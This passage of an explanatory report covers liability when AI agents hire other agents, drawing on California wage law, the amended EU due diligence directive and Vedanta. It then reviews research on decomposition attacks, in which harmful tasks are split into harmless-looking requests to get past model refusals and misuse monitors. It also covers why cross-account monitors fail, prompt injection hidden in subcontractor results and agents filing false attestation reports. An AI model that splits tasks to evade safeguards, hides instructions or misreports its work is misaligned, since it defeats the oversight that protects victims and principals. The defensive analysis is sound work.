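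The current version is section 218.9 of the state's Labor Code, whose text Counsel Stack publishes. It covers private building contracts made since the start of 2026. The direct contractor, which contracts with the building's owner, owes any wages, benefits and interest that a subcontractor "at any tier" has failed to pay. Its liability is limited to what the worker was due under their own agreement or union contract.

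The contractor is liable for the unpaid wages even if it was careful or had never heard of the subcontractor. It avoids penalties, however, if it didn't know about the missing pay, regularly reviewed the subcontractor's payroll records, acted to correct any failure it discovered, and, before making its final payment, obtained a statement signed under penalty of perjury that the workers had been paid.

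The contractor also has powers to match this duty. It can demand payroll records from subcontractors at lower tiers and, if its contract listed the documents it would need, withhold payment until they arrive. It can also require the subcontractor it hires to agree to reimburse it, even for debts that arise at lower tiers.

### Due diligence in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024) requires very large companies to look for harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations and those of their subsidiaries and business partners, and to prevent or end it. A business partner can be indirect, meaning the large company has no contract with it.

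Lawmakers cut the directive back before it applied. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) requires EU countries to apply the narrower rules from 26 July 2029. The rules will cover EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and 1.5 billion euros in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and 450 million euros.

A company must first use information it can reasonably obtain to work out where in its chain harm is most likely and most severe, and then examine those areas closely. If several areas look equally risky, it may start with its direct partners. It doesn't have to find every problem, and regulators can't fine it for one it missed despite taking appropriate measures. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover.

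The original directive also gave victims a right to compensation from a company that had intentionally or negligently failed to carry out its duties, but not if its business partners alone had caused the damage. The amendment deleted both the right and the exception. National law now determines whether a company is liable, and if it is, the victim must receive full compensation.

### A parent company and a copper mine

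In *Vedanta v Lungowe*, Zambian villagers sued the Zambian company that ran a copper mine and its parent, Vedanta, in England over alleged toxic emissions from the mine. The UK Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Confirms Zambia Environmental Group Claims Can Proceed Against Parent Company* (2019).

A parent company's responsibility for harm caused by its subsidiary depends on how far the parent took over, controlled, supervised or advised the management of the operations in question. Ownership alone isn't enough. The blog Corporate Law and Governance (2019) quotes Lord Briggs, who gave the judgment, as saying that a parent can take on a duty to outsiders if it writes policies for its whole group, trains and supervises its subsidiaries to follow them, and enforces them. He added that a parent might also become responsible if it publicly claims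 to supervise its subsidiaries in this way, even if it doesn't.

The court decided only whether English courts could hear the claim, as Cambridge University Press' *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care* (2019) points out, though the ruling is often cited as if Vedanta had lost. More than 2,500 villagers later settled, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Vedanta Resources PLC and another (Appellants) v Lungowe and others (Respondents)* records, so no judge decided whether Vedanta had owed them a duty or broken it.

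| | California's wage law | EU directive, as amended | *Vedanta* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The contractor that deals with the owner | Very large companies | A parent that took part in running a subsidiary's operations |
| For what | Unpaid wages, benefits and interest, and sometimes penalties | Its own failure to look for harm and act on it | Harm caused by its own carelessness in that role |
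| How far down | Every tier | The whole supply chain in principle, the riskiest parts in practice | As far as its involvement reaches |
| Defence | None for wages; monitoring and a sworn statement against penalties | It took appropriate measures | It left the subsidiary to run itself, or took reasonable care |

None of these rules covers the family archive, but each could be a model for a rule that did. Under a rule like California's, A would owe the woman 12,000 euros even though it had never heard of C. Under a rule like the EU's, A would have to check its riskiest handoffs, and could avoid liability if a reasonable check would not have revealed the danger.

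A rule based on *Vedanta* would probably not hold A liable, because A's agent didn't supervise how B's agent worked. The villagers' case was about a subsidiary, but the court applied ordinary principles of negligence, and Opinio Juris' *Implication of UK Supreme Court decision in Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019) considers what the decision could mean for suppliers. The woman's best argument would be that A had advertised that it vetted and monitored every agent it hired. However, A could avoid liability under this rule by supervising no agents and promising nothing, which is the opposite of what she would want.

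### Evidence of effects

There is little evidence about how well these rules work. California has the longest experience with them, since the first version of its rules covered contracts from 2018. The California Legislature's *SB 597* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's vote, says the earlier laws gave contractors a clear incentive to choose reputable subcontractors and monitor them. It gives no figures for wages recovered, or for subcontractors that lost work because contractors considered them too risky.

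In 2025 the bill's author still cited a state enforcement office that called wage theft in construction "rampant", so the earlier laws hadn't ended it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites an estimate that workers in three metropolitan areas lost an average of $2.3 billion to $4.6 billion a year from 2014 to 2023 because employers paid them less than the minimum wage. But the estimate covers every industry and begins before the first law, so it can't show what happened on building sites.

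The cost to California's contractors seems bearable. The state's building industry association supported the 2025 revision, and the Assembly's analysis listed no opposition. This is limited evidence, because the revision mostly repaired an existing law after a court ruled that federal pension law overrode part of it. The revision also gave contractors a new way to avoid liability for unpaid benefit contributions, by paying with a cheque made out jointly to the subcontractor and the benefit fund.

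The European Union's due diligence rules drew complaints about cost before they had produced any results. The directive amending them quotes a report on competitiveness that called them "a major source of regulatory burden". It also says there is evidence that small suppliers receive disproportionate requests for information, although this concerns related rules on sustainability reporting. Large companies can pass compliance work down the supply chain by sending questionnaires. From 2029, they may ask a partner with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if they can't reasonably get it another way.

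Lawmakers have also tried to stop companies from dropping suppliers too quickly or using paperwork to avoid liability. A company must treat suspending a supplier as a last resort, and doesn't have to suspend one if doing so would cause clearly worse harm. Contract clauses and outside audits don't protect a company from liability. Similarly, a signed statement doesn't protect a California contractor from penalties unless the contractor has also looked at the payroll. These rules suggest that lawmakers expected companies to comply only on paper, but they don't show how common this is.

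Unpaid wages are easy to recover because the worker's agreement states the amount and the payroll shows whether the employer paid it. The woman's condition about originals, by contrast, was one sentence in a message, and nobody knew what breaking it would cost until the bill came. So even if California's rule works well for wages, a similar rule for agents would be harder to monitor and price.

### Liability firebreaks

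Tomašev and colleagues propose a "liability firebreak" for agents, which resembles California's rule. The firebreak is a point, set in advance by contract, at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. An agent that accepts liability in effect insures the user against mistakes by the agents it hires.

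An agent has no money of its own, so its operator would have to accept the liability. The operator could, for example, instruct its agent to accept liability for losses of up to 5,000 euros and to ask the customer about anything riskier.

In the archive case, A's agent would reach a firebreak before giving B's agent the power to delete. If A accepted liability, the woman could claim her 12,000 euros from A without finding out what B and C had done. If A declined, its agent would have to ask her. To make the question useful, the agent would have to tell her that another company's agent would be able to erase her originals permanently, and she would probably have said no. B's agent would face the same choice before hiring C's agent.

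Tomašev and colleagues call the liability "non-transitive" but don't define the term. They probably mean that A can't send the woman to B for her money. A could still claim from B, since they say elsewhere that A should hold B liable under the contract between A and B, and that B can then turn to C.

They also leave open who bears the loss if the principal grants fresh authority and the work then goes wrong. If the woman's approval moved the risk to her, A would have a strong reason to ask her to approve everything so that it could avoid liability. The paper warns of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with no real control is placed in the chain to take the blame. It also warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them without thinking. Her approval should therefore widen what the agents may do, but leave the companies liable if the agents do it badly. For example,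 if she agreed that B's agent could delete duplicates and it deleted the originals, the companies should still be liable, because she had not agreed to that loss.

### Signed reports on a subcontractor

If A accepts liability for C's work, it will want to know how that work is going. But A has no contract with C, and B may not want its customer to know who its supplier is. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B's agent should monitor C's agent and send A's agent an attestation, which is a signed statement about another party's work. It might record that C's agent had finished the task, how good the result was and how much computing time it used.

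A's agent then checks B's ability to monitor C instead of monitoring C directly. For example, a trusted third party could certify B's monitoring. When B's agent delivers the work, it also passes on a signed statement from C's agent, so A's agent can verify that B's agent checked its subcontractor. In a longer chain, each agent would check the agent it hired and pass on that agent's signed statement.

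These reports could all have been truthful without revealing the loss, just as an escrow evaluator would probably have approved C's work. B's agent could truthfully have signed a report that C's agent had completed its task with excellent quality, because the mistake was in the task, which B's agent had written.

The report would be more useful if it included the exact instructions that B's agent gave C's agent. A's agent could then compare them with its own request and notice that the condition about originals was missing. Sending the instructions to A's agent before C's agent started work would be better still. B could do this without naming C, although A might learn something about how B divides its work.

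### Who finally pays for the archive

Suppose A has accepted liability and paid the woman 12,000 euros. Suppose also that B's contract with A and C's contract with B each require the hired company to reimburse any loss that it or its subcontractors cause by breaking the terms of the job. Who finally bears the loss then depends on who made the mistake and who can afford to reimburse it.

| What happened | Who finally bears the loss |
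|---|---|
| B's agent dropped the condition, as in the original case | B, because C's agent did what it was asked |
| B's agent passed the condition on and C's agent ignored it | C |
| The same, but C has no assets | B |
| The same, but neither B nor C has any assets | A |
| The same, but none of the three has any assets | The woman |

Each company thus bears the risk that the partner it chose can't pay. This seems fair, since B could have asked C for proof of insurance and the woman could not. This arrangement also makes it harder for an operator to profit by setting up a company with no assets, taking thousands of cheap jobs and closing it after the first large claim. Some building subcontractors dissolved in a similar way when they owed wages.

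Under a real contract, A may recover less. If B's standard terms limited its liability to a fee of, say, 40 euros, A would bear the other 11,960. A's agent would have to notice this limit before hiring B's agent, and either negotiate or look elsewhere. A would also have to prove in court that B broke their contract, which could cost more than the claim is worth.

Holding back payment would help A less than it helps a building contractor. Wages make up a large part of a building subcontractor's fee, so the money still owed to it may cover much of the debt. In the escrow example, C's fee was only 20 euros, and a deposit that covered the loss would have been too expensive for such a small job.

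### The price of insurance

Insurance could cover the loss when nobody further down the chain can pay. The following rough estimate of what insurance would cost A uses invented figures.

- A takes 10,000 jobs a year.
- One job in 2,000 causes a loss of 12,000 euros, and each loss is independent of the others.
- A recovers nothing from the companies it hires.
- The insurer charges 50% more than the expected losses, to cover its costs, its profit and the risk of a bad year.

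A can expect five losses a year, costing 60,000 euros in total, or 6 euros per job. The premium is 9 euros per job. If A could recover half of these losses from B and other partners, and the insurer took this into account, the premium would fall to 4.50 euros. Good contracts with subcontractors would therefore save A money directly.

A small operator with 100 jobs a year would also pay 9 euros per job, or 900 euros a year. Without insurance, it would have no losses in most years, but in about one year in twenty it would face a bill of at least 12,000 euros, which might ruin it. A is large enough to take the risk itself. In about three years out of four it would have between three and seven losses, so it could set money aside for them and save the insurer's extra 3 euros per job.

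The assumption that losses are independent matters most. A faulty update to C's agent could destroy 500 archives in a week, costing 6 million euros, as much as A would expect to lose in a hundred years. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents built on the same few models may fail together. An insurer that shared this worry would charge more, limit its total payments or exclude such events.

Insurance also gives A less reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for its mistakes. An insurer can limit this by making A pay the first part of each claim, or by charging less if A's agent hires only approved partners and keeps records of its handoffs. By choosing which partners to approve, the insurer might effectively decide which agents get hired.

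### Arguments for and against main-contractor liability

The woman knows only A, so the biggest advantage for her is having one company to claim from. She would not have to find out who B and C were, prove which agent made the mistake, or sue three companies over 12,000 euros. A is also better placed than she is to pursue B, because it has its contract with B and its own copy of the request.

Liability would also give A a reason to choose partners well. At present, B's agent favors a careless converter that charges 20 euros over a careful one that charges 25. If careless converters destroyed one archive in 1,000 and careful ones one in 10,000, the expected losses would be 12 euros and 1.20 euros per job. The careful converter would then cost a company liable for those losses 26.20 euros per job on average, instead of 32. But B's agent can make this choice only if it has reliable data on how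 often each converter fails, and ratings on open markets are too unreliable to provide it.

One objection is that the rule would favour large companies. They can cover occasional losses from their own funds, and their customers know they can pay. A's agent might refuse to hire small operators without insurance, even if their work was excellent. Insurers could offer cover by the job, and a marketplace could insure all its members together, but a new operator with no record might still pay more than its true risk warrants. Lawmakers could exempt small companies, as the EU does for due diligence, but the woman's protection would then depend on the size of the company she chose, which she may not know.

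Poorer customers could be worse off too. Tomašev and colleagues fear that if checking an agent's work is expensive, safety could become "a luxury good" and people with less money would have to use unchecked agents. They want a basic level of reliability for everyone and compulsory checks for certain tasks, such as financial transactions. Otherwise, agents that skip the checks could undercut those that don't.

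B might also lie in its reports. A signature proves that B's agent sent the report, but not that the agent checked C's work. A dishonest subcontractor could also hide instructions in its results to trick the AI system that checks them. In California, a subcontractor that signs a false statement about wages commits a crime, but a false report from an agent may only hurt its operator's reputation somewhat. Certification would help if the certifier made surprise checks instead of only reading B's procedures.

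However, false reports matter less to the woman if A has accepted liability, because A must pay her whatever the reports contain. A could also use a false report as evidence when claiming its money back from B. The objection is much stronger if A can use a favourable report as a defence, because A would then want good reports more than good work. The EU's refusal to treat outside audits as a defence is therefore worth copying.

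A could also object that making it pay for a stranger's mistake is unfair. It never chose C, and under A2A even B's agent can't see how C's agent works. California accepts this unfairness for wages, but it lets the main contractor demand records from lower tiers and withhold payment. A would need similar rights against B and C. It already has some control because it sets the first rules in the chain. It can refuse to pass on the power to delete, forbid B to subcontract, or allow subcontracting only to insured operators. Making A liable would be unreasonable if it could not set such rules.

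The objection that A might refuse is harder to answer. Firebreaks are contract terms, and nothing in the proposal obliges an operator to offer them. Customers who understood the risk might prefer a company that did, but the woman didn't know there was a chain. A marketplace could require its members to offer firebreaks. On the open market, only a law could impose them, and it could be enforced only against operators that a court could identify.

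### Joint liability, proportional fault or a presumption

Srinivasan lists three ways lawmakers could divide liability between companies whose agents hired each other, but does not choose one. The companies could be jointly and severally liable, each could pay in proportion to its fault, or the law could presume that the developer of the first agent is primarily responsible unless that developer proves otherwise.

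| | Joint and several liability | Proportional fault | Presumption against the first agent's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the woman must prove | That at least one company she can find is liable | That each company she claims from is liable, and for what share | That the chain caused her loss |
| If C is partly at fault but has no assets | The other liable companies cover C's share | She loses C's share | The developer pays, unless it rebuts the presumption |
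| If nobody kept records | She may recover nothing | She may recover nothing | The developer pays, because it can't rebut the presumption |
| Main weakness | A company with a small share may pay everything | The victim bears the risk of missing companies | The developer may have done nothing wrong |

The first two options are close to the rules in California and Arizona. Proportional fault is fairer to the companies, because none of them pays for another's mistakes. But the companies can check more easily than the woman can whether their partners are able to pay, so they should bear the risk that one isn't.

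Joint liability doesn't solve the problem of missing records that worries Srinivasan, because the woman must still show that a company is liable before it has to pay for the others. She can rely on the presumption without records, and it gives the first agent's developer a reason to keep them, since the developer will need them to defend itself.

How much the presumption helps the woman depends on what A must prove to rebut it. A's records would show that its agent passed her condition on correctly. If that were enough, A would avoid liability and she would have to start again with B, though she would at least know B's name. If A also had to show that passing on the power to delete was reasonable, she would have a better chance. The rule would protect her most if the presumption could affect which company finally bore the cost but never delay her payment.

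Making the developer liable is also questionable. In the earlier example under EU law, each company had developed its own agent. But suppose A rented its agent from a developer. The developer wrote the software that chooses partners, but A decided to offer the agent for family archives, took the woman's money and promised to keep the originals. A firebreak would put the liability on A, the operator. A developer is probably easier to find and may have more money, but making it pay first would give A less reason to set strict limits on the agent.

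Lawmakers could combine these rules. A would pay the woman in full, as a California contractor pays a subcontractor's workers, and would then recover from B and C according to their fault. The presumption would apply only between the companies, so if the records were missing, the loss would stay with the company that should have kept them. This would not help if A had no money, so lawmakers could also require operators to carry insurance before their agents may hire other agents with a customer's authority.

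Some customers will have no company in A's position. If the woman ran the first agent on her own computer, she would have to insure herself under a firebreak. Srinivasan's presumption would fall on the developer, which might be a group of volunteers who gave the software away. In that case it would make more sense to treat B as the main contractor, because B would be the first company anyone had paid to do the work.

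## Screening split tasks: an experiment with unlinkable accounts

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent mistakes, but it does little to stop a principal who intends harm and hides from anyone who might sue. To stop such a principal, the companies in the chain would have to notice the harmful task while their agents were working on it. That is difficult when each company receives only a piece of the task. In the archive case, C received only a piece, and a thief could have sent it an identical request.

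AI providers try to refuse harmful requests, but someone can get round this by dividing a harmful task into requests that each look harmless and combining the answers elsewhere. This is task splitting, which researchers call a decomposition attack. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt demonstrated it in 2024 by having a weak model without safeguards pass harmless-looking subtasks to a stronger, safer model and combine the answers.

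### Requests that look harmless one at a time

Suppose 1,000 people a month ask a service for a small piece of code for ordinary reasons, and an attacker asks for the same piece in similar words. A screen that checks each request on its own can't distinguish the attacker's from the rest. If it blocks them all, it turns away 1,000 legitimate customers, and if it allows them all, the attacker gets the code. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because the attacker differs from the other customers only in how they use the code.

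Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested agents on 253 harmful tasks involving databases, messages and cloud storage, such as tampering with invoices or audit logs. The leading commercial agents often refused the whole tasks but rarely refused the pieces when the tasks were split up. Three safety classifiers labelled about 97% of the pieces harmless. The researchers had designed the pieces to look harmless, so this result shows that such pieces exist, not how often a real attacker would manage to produce them.

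Splitting can also give an attacker answers that a direct question would not. For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 dangerous multiple-choice questions about biology that weak models usually got wrong and safer models usually refused. When asked directly, GPT-5 got about 1% right because it refused nearly all of them. When a small model split the questions and combined GPT-5's answers, it got 51% right.

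People have already divided up harmful work in this way. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to carry out a campaign. According to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a program outside Anthropic's service split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic recognised the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. The outside program acted as the first agent, and the sessions acted as subcontracted agents, each with information about only its own task.

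The 2025 paper by Brown and colleagues describes two other cases. In the first, the man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT several separate questions instead of asking how to build a bomb. In the second, fraudsters used AI models for each step of applying for jobs under false identities. Such reports cover only the cases that somebody discovered, so they can't show how common task splitting is.

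### Monitors that read a whole history

A monitor is more likely to detect a split task if it considers a customer's requests together. For their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues built a monitor that keeps up to 30 of each customer's most suspicious requests and has a language model judge them as a set. They measured accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. One model scored 0.71 when it judged requests singly and 0.86 when it judged the stored set. A smaller model improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, and an attacker who adapted to the monitor could still cause many false alarms. The method also requires the service to know that all the requests came from one customer.

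Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitors on simulated conversations between a user and an agent. Most caught between 78% and 96% of the split tasks when allowed to wrongly flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. Their timing was worse, with the first flag coming between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task in only 14% to 50% of cases, depending on the monitor. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. An early flag still stops the attacker, but Pramod and colleagues found that early flags were often reactions to preparatory steps that a harmless user might also take.

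A limit of 10% is also generous. At a service with a million harmless sessions a day, it would allow 100,000 interruptions. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports that a monitor for hacking flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. At that rate, the same service would still interrupt 5,600 harmless sessions a day.

### Linking requests from different accounts

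If an attacker uses several accounts, no single history contains the whole task. Researchers have therefore tried to connect requests by their content.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, trained a small model to search past requests for ones that might serve the same goal as a new one. A language model then judged the new request together with the ones retrieved. With five related requests, the judging models recognised 59% to 77% of the requests that belonged to harmful tasks, compared with 39% to 54% with only one. Between 86% and 95% of the requests they flagged were harmful, but that share would be lower at a real service, where harmful requests are much rarer than in the test data. Liao and colleagues warn that the system could block a harmless request by grouping it with unrelated ones, and that a service would have to store and search sensitive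 conversations.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that uses no account data and instead compares the aim of each request with the aims of earlier requests from all users. In the paper's tests, it caught more than 76% of harmful tasks and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

The 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues groups similar requests from all accounts into clusters and has a language model examine a cluster only when it contains enough suspicious requests. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% of attacks and blocked 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 66% of attacks and blocked 1.5% of harmless conversations, while an ordinary monitor with the same rate of false blocks caught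 55% of attacks. A real service probably has a far higher proportion of harmless traffic, and Brown and colleagues say their monitor doesn't solve the problem.

These results depend on which harmless requests the tests included. Brown and colleagues mixed their attacks into general coding and web sessions, most of which had little in common with the attacks. Attacks are much harder for a monitor to detect if many harmless customers ask for exactly the same pieces of work as the attacker.

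### Linkable groups and pooled answers

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment built around such customers. Its lead author had also led the work on TwinGate.

A linkable group is the set of requests that a service can tell come from the same source, based on evidence such as the account, the timing or the network route. This grouping can be wrong, since one person may use several accounts and several people may share one. Safety depends on which requests have answers that end up with the same party, and the service can't observe this. Sun and colleagues call a party that can pool answers an access coalition.

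Suppose three accounts each request one piece of a harmful task. In one case, a single attacker controls all three and pools the answers. In the other, the accounts belong to three strangers who never meet. If the requests, times and accounts are the same in both cases, every monitor has to treat the cases the same way. More computing power wouldn't help a monitor tell them apart. Neither would examining the model's draft answers or internal activity, because the service computes those from the same requests.

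Sun and colleagues then asked how well the best possible defence could do. They gave an imaginary defender the full history of requests, unlimited computing power, every linkable group and perfect knowledge of what each request would provide. It lacked only knowledge of who would pool the answers.

### The tasks and their harmless counterparts

The experiment began with 491 invented programming tasks that had a harmful purpose and ran only in a closed test environment. A task qualified only if two commercial models refused it outright, the attacker's own model couldn't do it alone, and the service would answer each piece separately. The answers also had to pass automatic tests, individually and combined. Of the 491 tasks, 262 qualified.

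Each piece asks for one operation, a function with its own test. For every operation, Sun and colleagues generated requests for the same thing in a harmless context and kept those whose answers passed the same test. They chose the 91 tasks in which every operation had at least ten such requests. These tasks contain 365 operations, about four each, and 11,393 harmless requests, about 31 per operation. They used a separate collection of 1.5 million ordinary requests to measure how often a defence would block customers who wanted something unrelated.

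In each test, one of the matching requests counted as the attacker's and the others as harmless. Sun and colleagues rotated these roles so that a defence couldn't succeed by recognising how the attacker wrote.

### What full protection would cost

The service can stop a task by blocking just one of the task's operations. But it can't tell which request for that operation is the attacker's, so it has to block them all. The least disruptive choice for each task is to block the operation with the fewest harmless requests.

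Let D be the number of harmless requests the service would block if it did this for all the tasks, and let B be the number it blocks on average. Suppose the attacker tries each request once, and nothing about the accounts separates the attacker from harmless users. The lowest attack success that any defence can achieve is then

attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D).

In the best defence, the service either blocks the chosen operation of every task, with probability B/D, or blocks nothing. Once B reaches D, it always blocks the chosen operations and no attack succeeds.

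| | One harmless request per operation | All the harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number of harmless requests | 365 | 11,393 |
| D | 91 | 1,998 |
| Share blocked for full protection, D ÷ number | 24.9% | 17.5% |
| Attack success if the service blocks 1% | 96% | 94% |

With one harmless request per operation, D is 91, because the service has to block one request for each task. If it can block only 1% of the 365 requests, B is 3.65 and attack success is 1 − 3.65/91, or about 96%. So even perfect understanding of every request offers very little protection under that limit.

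The figures apply when no two tasks need the same operation. If tasks overlap, blocking one operation can stop several tasks. When Sun and colleagues let tasks share 80% of the operations, full protection blocked 13.4% of harmless requests instead of 17.5%, which is still far above 1%.

Repeated attempts weaken protection further. Each one gives the attacker another chance, and the attacker can see from the response whether the request got through. The service learns less, because it can't tell whether a blocked request came from an attacker or a customer. For any fixed, low rate of false blocks, attack success approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows.

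### Ten policies under two limits

Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, including no defence. A policy could block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same operations and at most 0.5% of ordinary requests. The table shows the results when the attacker had one attempt, first on 21 of the 91 tasks and then on 23 tasks from families new to the defences. "Blocked" refers to harmless requests for the same operations.

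| Policy | Attack success | Blocked | Attack success, new families | Blocked, new families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word patterns in the current request | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Harm classifier for the current request | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Search for earlier requests with a similar aim | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters of similar requests across accounts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
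| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Comparison with a list of protected tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Neutral record of what each request provides | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching with known operations | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of operations, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

No policy exceeded the limit for ordinary requests. The running summary was the best of those that also kept to the 1% limit on the first set of tasks, but it stopped only about one attack in forty. On the new families it stopped nearly all attacks, but only by turning away almost two thirds of the harmless customers. Even with the best settings for the new families, 96% of attacks still succeeded when a policy could block 1% of the harmless requests, and 60% when it could block 10%. In the hardest tests on the new families,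 which had the most harmless requests, every policy within the limits let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt and all of them on the second.

Five of the eight scoring methods scored between 0.97 and 0.99 at separating requests for protected operations from ordinary traffic, where 0.5 is chance. But when Sun and colleagues removed a standard opening that appeared only in the harmless requests, the methods scored between 0.49 and 0.54 at separating the attacker's requests from harmless ones for the same operation. Better language understanding would not raise these lower scores.

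The search for similar aims is TwinGate, and the policy that uses clusters is adapted from the 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues. Both did well in their original tests but blocked nothing here. The adaptation may be part of the reason, since Sun and colleagues used a small model as the judge, and their version of TwinGate at first read only the opening of each request. After they fixed this, it recognised operations better but still couldn't block any attack within the limits. The harmless requests probably explain more of the difference, because a cluster of similar requests is suspicious when an attack is mixed with unrelated traffic but normal when thirty strangers want the same function.

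### How far the results carry over

An attack success of 100% refers only to tasks that had already passed the qualifying tests. With no defence in place, 229 of the original 491 tasks failed those tests, so the result doesn't show that an attacker can split any harmful task. All the tasks were small programs, chosen because a computer can check whether the pieces work together. A plan that needs laboratory skill, physical materials or other people's cooperation may be much harder to assemble from separate answers.

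The harmless traffic was artificial too. Public records of conversations with AI models don't show who pools answers or which accounts belong together, so Sun and colleagues had to assume different arrangements. Their policies used only the requests, although some of the original systems also use the model's answers or the agent's actions. An agent's actions could reveal a link that its requests don't, for example if two accounts send their results to the same place.

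The 1% limit is also open to dispute. In one of the tests, only 0.061% of harmless requests asked for a protected operation. If the policy with perfect knowledge blocked a quarter of those, it would refuse about 0.016% of all harmless requests, which many companies would accept. Sun and colleagues reject this calculation because it understates the defence's burden on legitimate users. They have a point, since the refusals would fall on the few customers who need those functions, and a real service would have to protect against far more than 91 tasks. But if the harm is serious enough, refusing a quarter of a small group of customers may still be reasonable. No service has perfect knowledge, however, so a real policy would refuse more harmless requests than this.

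### When harmless users return

Screening works much better if harmless users return in groups the service recognises. Suppose a software company has used the same account for years and regularly requests one of the protected operations. The service can let familiar groups like this one through and block the first request from a new group. This stops an attacker who uses a new account and tries only once.

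Sun and colleagues compared two extremes using the same requests. To stop every attack, the service also had to block about 0.8% of harmless requests when all the harmless requests for an operation came from one stable group, and 17.5% when every harmless user arrived through a new group.

Most real services probably fall between the two. Sun and colleagues generated hundreds of arrangements at random and allowed the service to block 1% of harmless requests. Attack success was about 80% in the middle case, but it ranged from 36% to 91% even after excluding the most extreme tenth of the arrangements. Even in the arrangement that favoured the service most, an attacker with two attempts succeeded 37% of the time.

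### How subcontracting could remove this advantage

Sun and colleagues didn't test agents that hire other agents, so the claim that subcontracting would take away much of this advantage is an inference from their results.

Honest agents split tasks too. B's agent sent C's agent one piece of a larger job without explaining the rest, as an attacker would. If C treated every incomplete request as suspicious, it would reject most of its ordinary requests.

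Intermediaries also make linkable groups less informative. C's returning customer is B, who passes on requests from many principals C doesn't know. If C trusts B's account because it is familiar, a thief who hires B benefits from that trust. If C blocks B after discovering the thief, B's honest customers lose the service too. New accounts also become less suspicious, because an honest agent may hire a converter it has never used before, perhaps under an identity created for that one job.

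A mathematical result about a different threat supports this inference. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) considers attackers who use many accounts to copy an AI model. Suppose an honest group of accounts whose requests look just like the attackers' appears in a share π of weeks. If the monitor may raise a false alarm in at most a share α of weeks, its chance of detecting the attackers is at most α/π. For example, if π is 50% and α is 1%, that chance is at most 2%. Before agents hired each other, a set of accounts working on parts of one job may have been unusual enough to stand out. If subcontracting makes it routine, π rises and the maximum chance of detection falls.

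This may not have happened yet. Most groups of agents still work inside one company, so many services can probably still recognise their regular customers. Intermediaries such as B could also help with screening, because B received a fuller description of the job than C did and knows which customer sent it. But B can't supply the missing context if the attacker splits the task before hiring B, or sends the pieces through several companies like B.

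### Remedies outside the request

Sun and colleagues name several ways around these limits. Each either gives the service information that isn't in the requests or restricts what an attacker can do with the answers. The experiment didn't test them.

In the same experiment, a reference policy given information about who would pool the answers could stop every attack without blocking any harmless requests. Knowing who is behind a request therefore helps more here than a better classifier would. A credential that showed the same pseudonym whenever a person returned would be enough for the service to group that person's requests without knowing their name.

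In a chain, however, C would need a pseudonym for the principal as well as for B. A's and B's agents would have to pass it down, and C could then build a history of the principal even though she had never heard of C. An attacker might also borrow or buy other people's credentials, or send each piece of the task to a different company. The companies could then link the pieces only if they shared information.

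**A cost for new identities.** A fee or deposit would make it more expensive to use many accounts and to try again after a block. If each new identity costs 50 euros, an attacker who uses one for each of four operations pays 200 euros, plus 50 for each retry through a new identity. That might deter someone who hopes to make a few hundred euros, but not a criminal group that expects to make 100,000. A higher price would keep out students and small firms. It would also penalise honest operators that create a new agent for every job, unless all of an operator's agents could share one identity, but sharing would again mix the operator's customers in one linkable group.

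A service could limit an agent to actions permitted for a specific purpose instead of trying to guess what its principal wants. For example, a security company's agent might be allowed to probe only computers whose owners had given signed permission. Splitting the job among several agents then wouldn't help an attacker, because none of them would have access to the victim's computer.

The check has to happen where the agent acts, because a dishonest principal can state a false purpose, and A2A has no standard field for a purpose. The check wouldn't have stopped a thief who had taken over the family's account, since the thief could have given the agents valid permission to delete. It also doesn't cover answers that are useful by themselves, such as a program the attacker can run at home.

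**Control over how answers are used.** The service could keep the code its model writes, run it in a closed environment and return only the results. An attacker would then have to combine the pieces where the service could observe it. This could work for calculations and data analysis, but a customer who orders a program usually wants the program itself, and nobody can stop a person from copying text out of a reply. It also doesn't suit subcontracting well, because B hires C to produce work that B can pass on to A. C could keep control only if A and B did their part of the job inside C's system, or if they promised to limit how they used the result and C could check that they had.

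## Split DNA orders and split bank deposits

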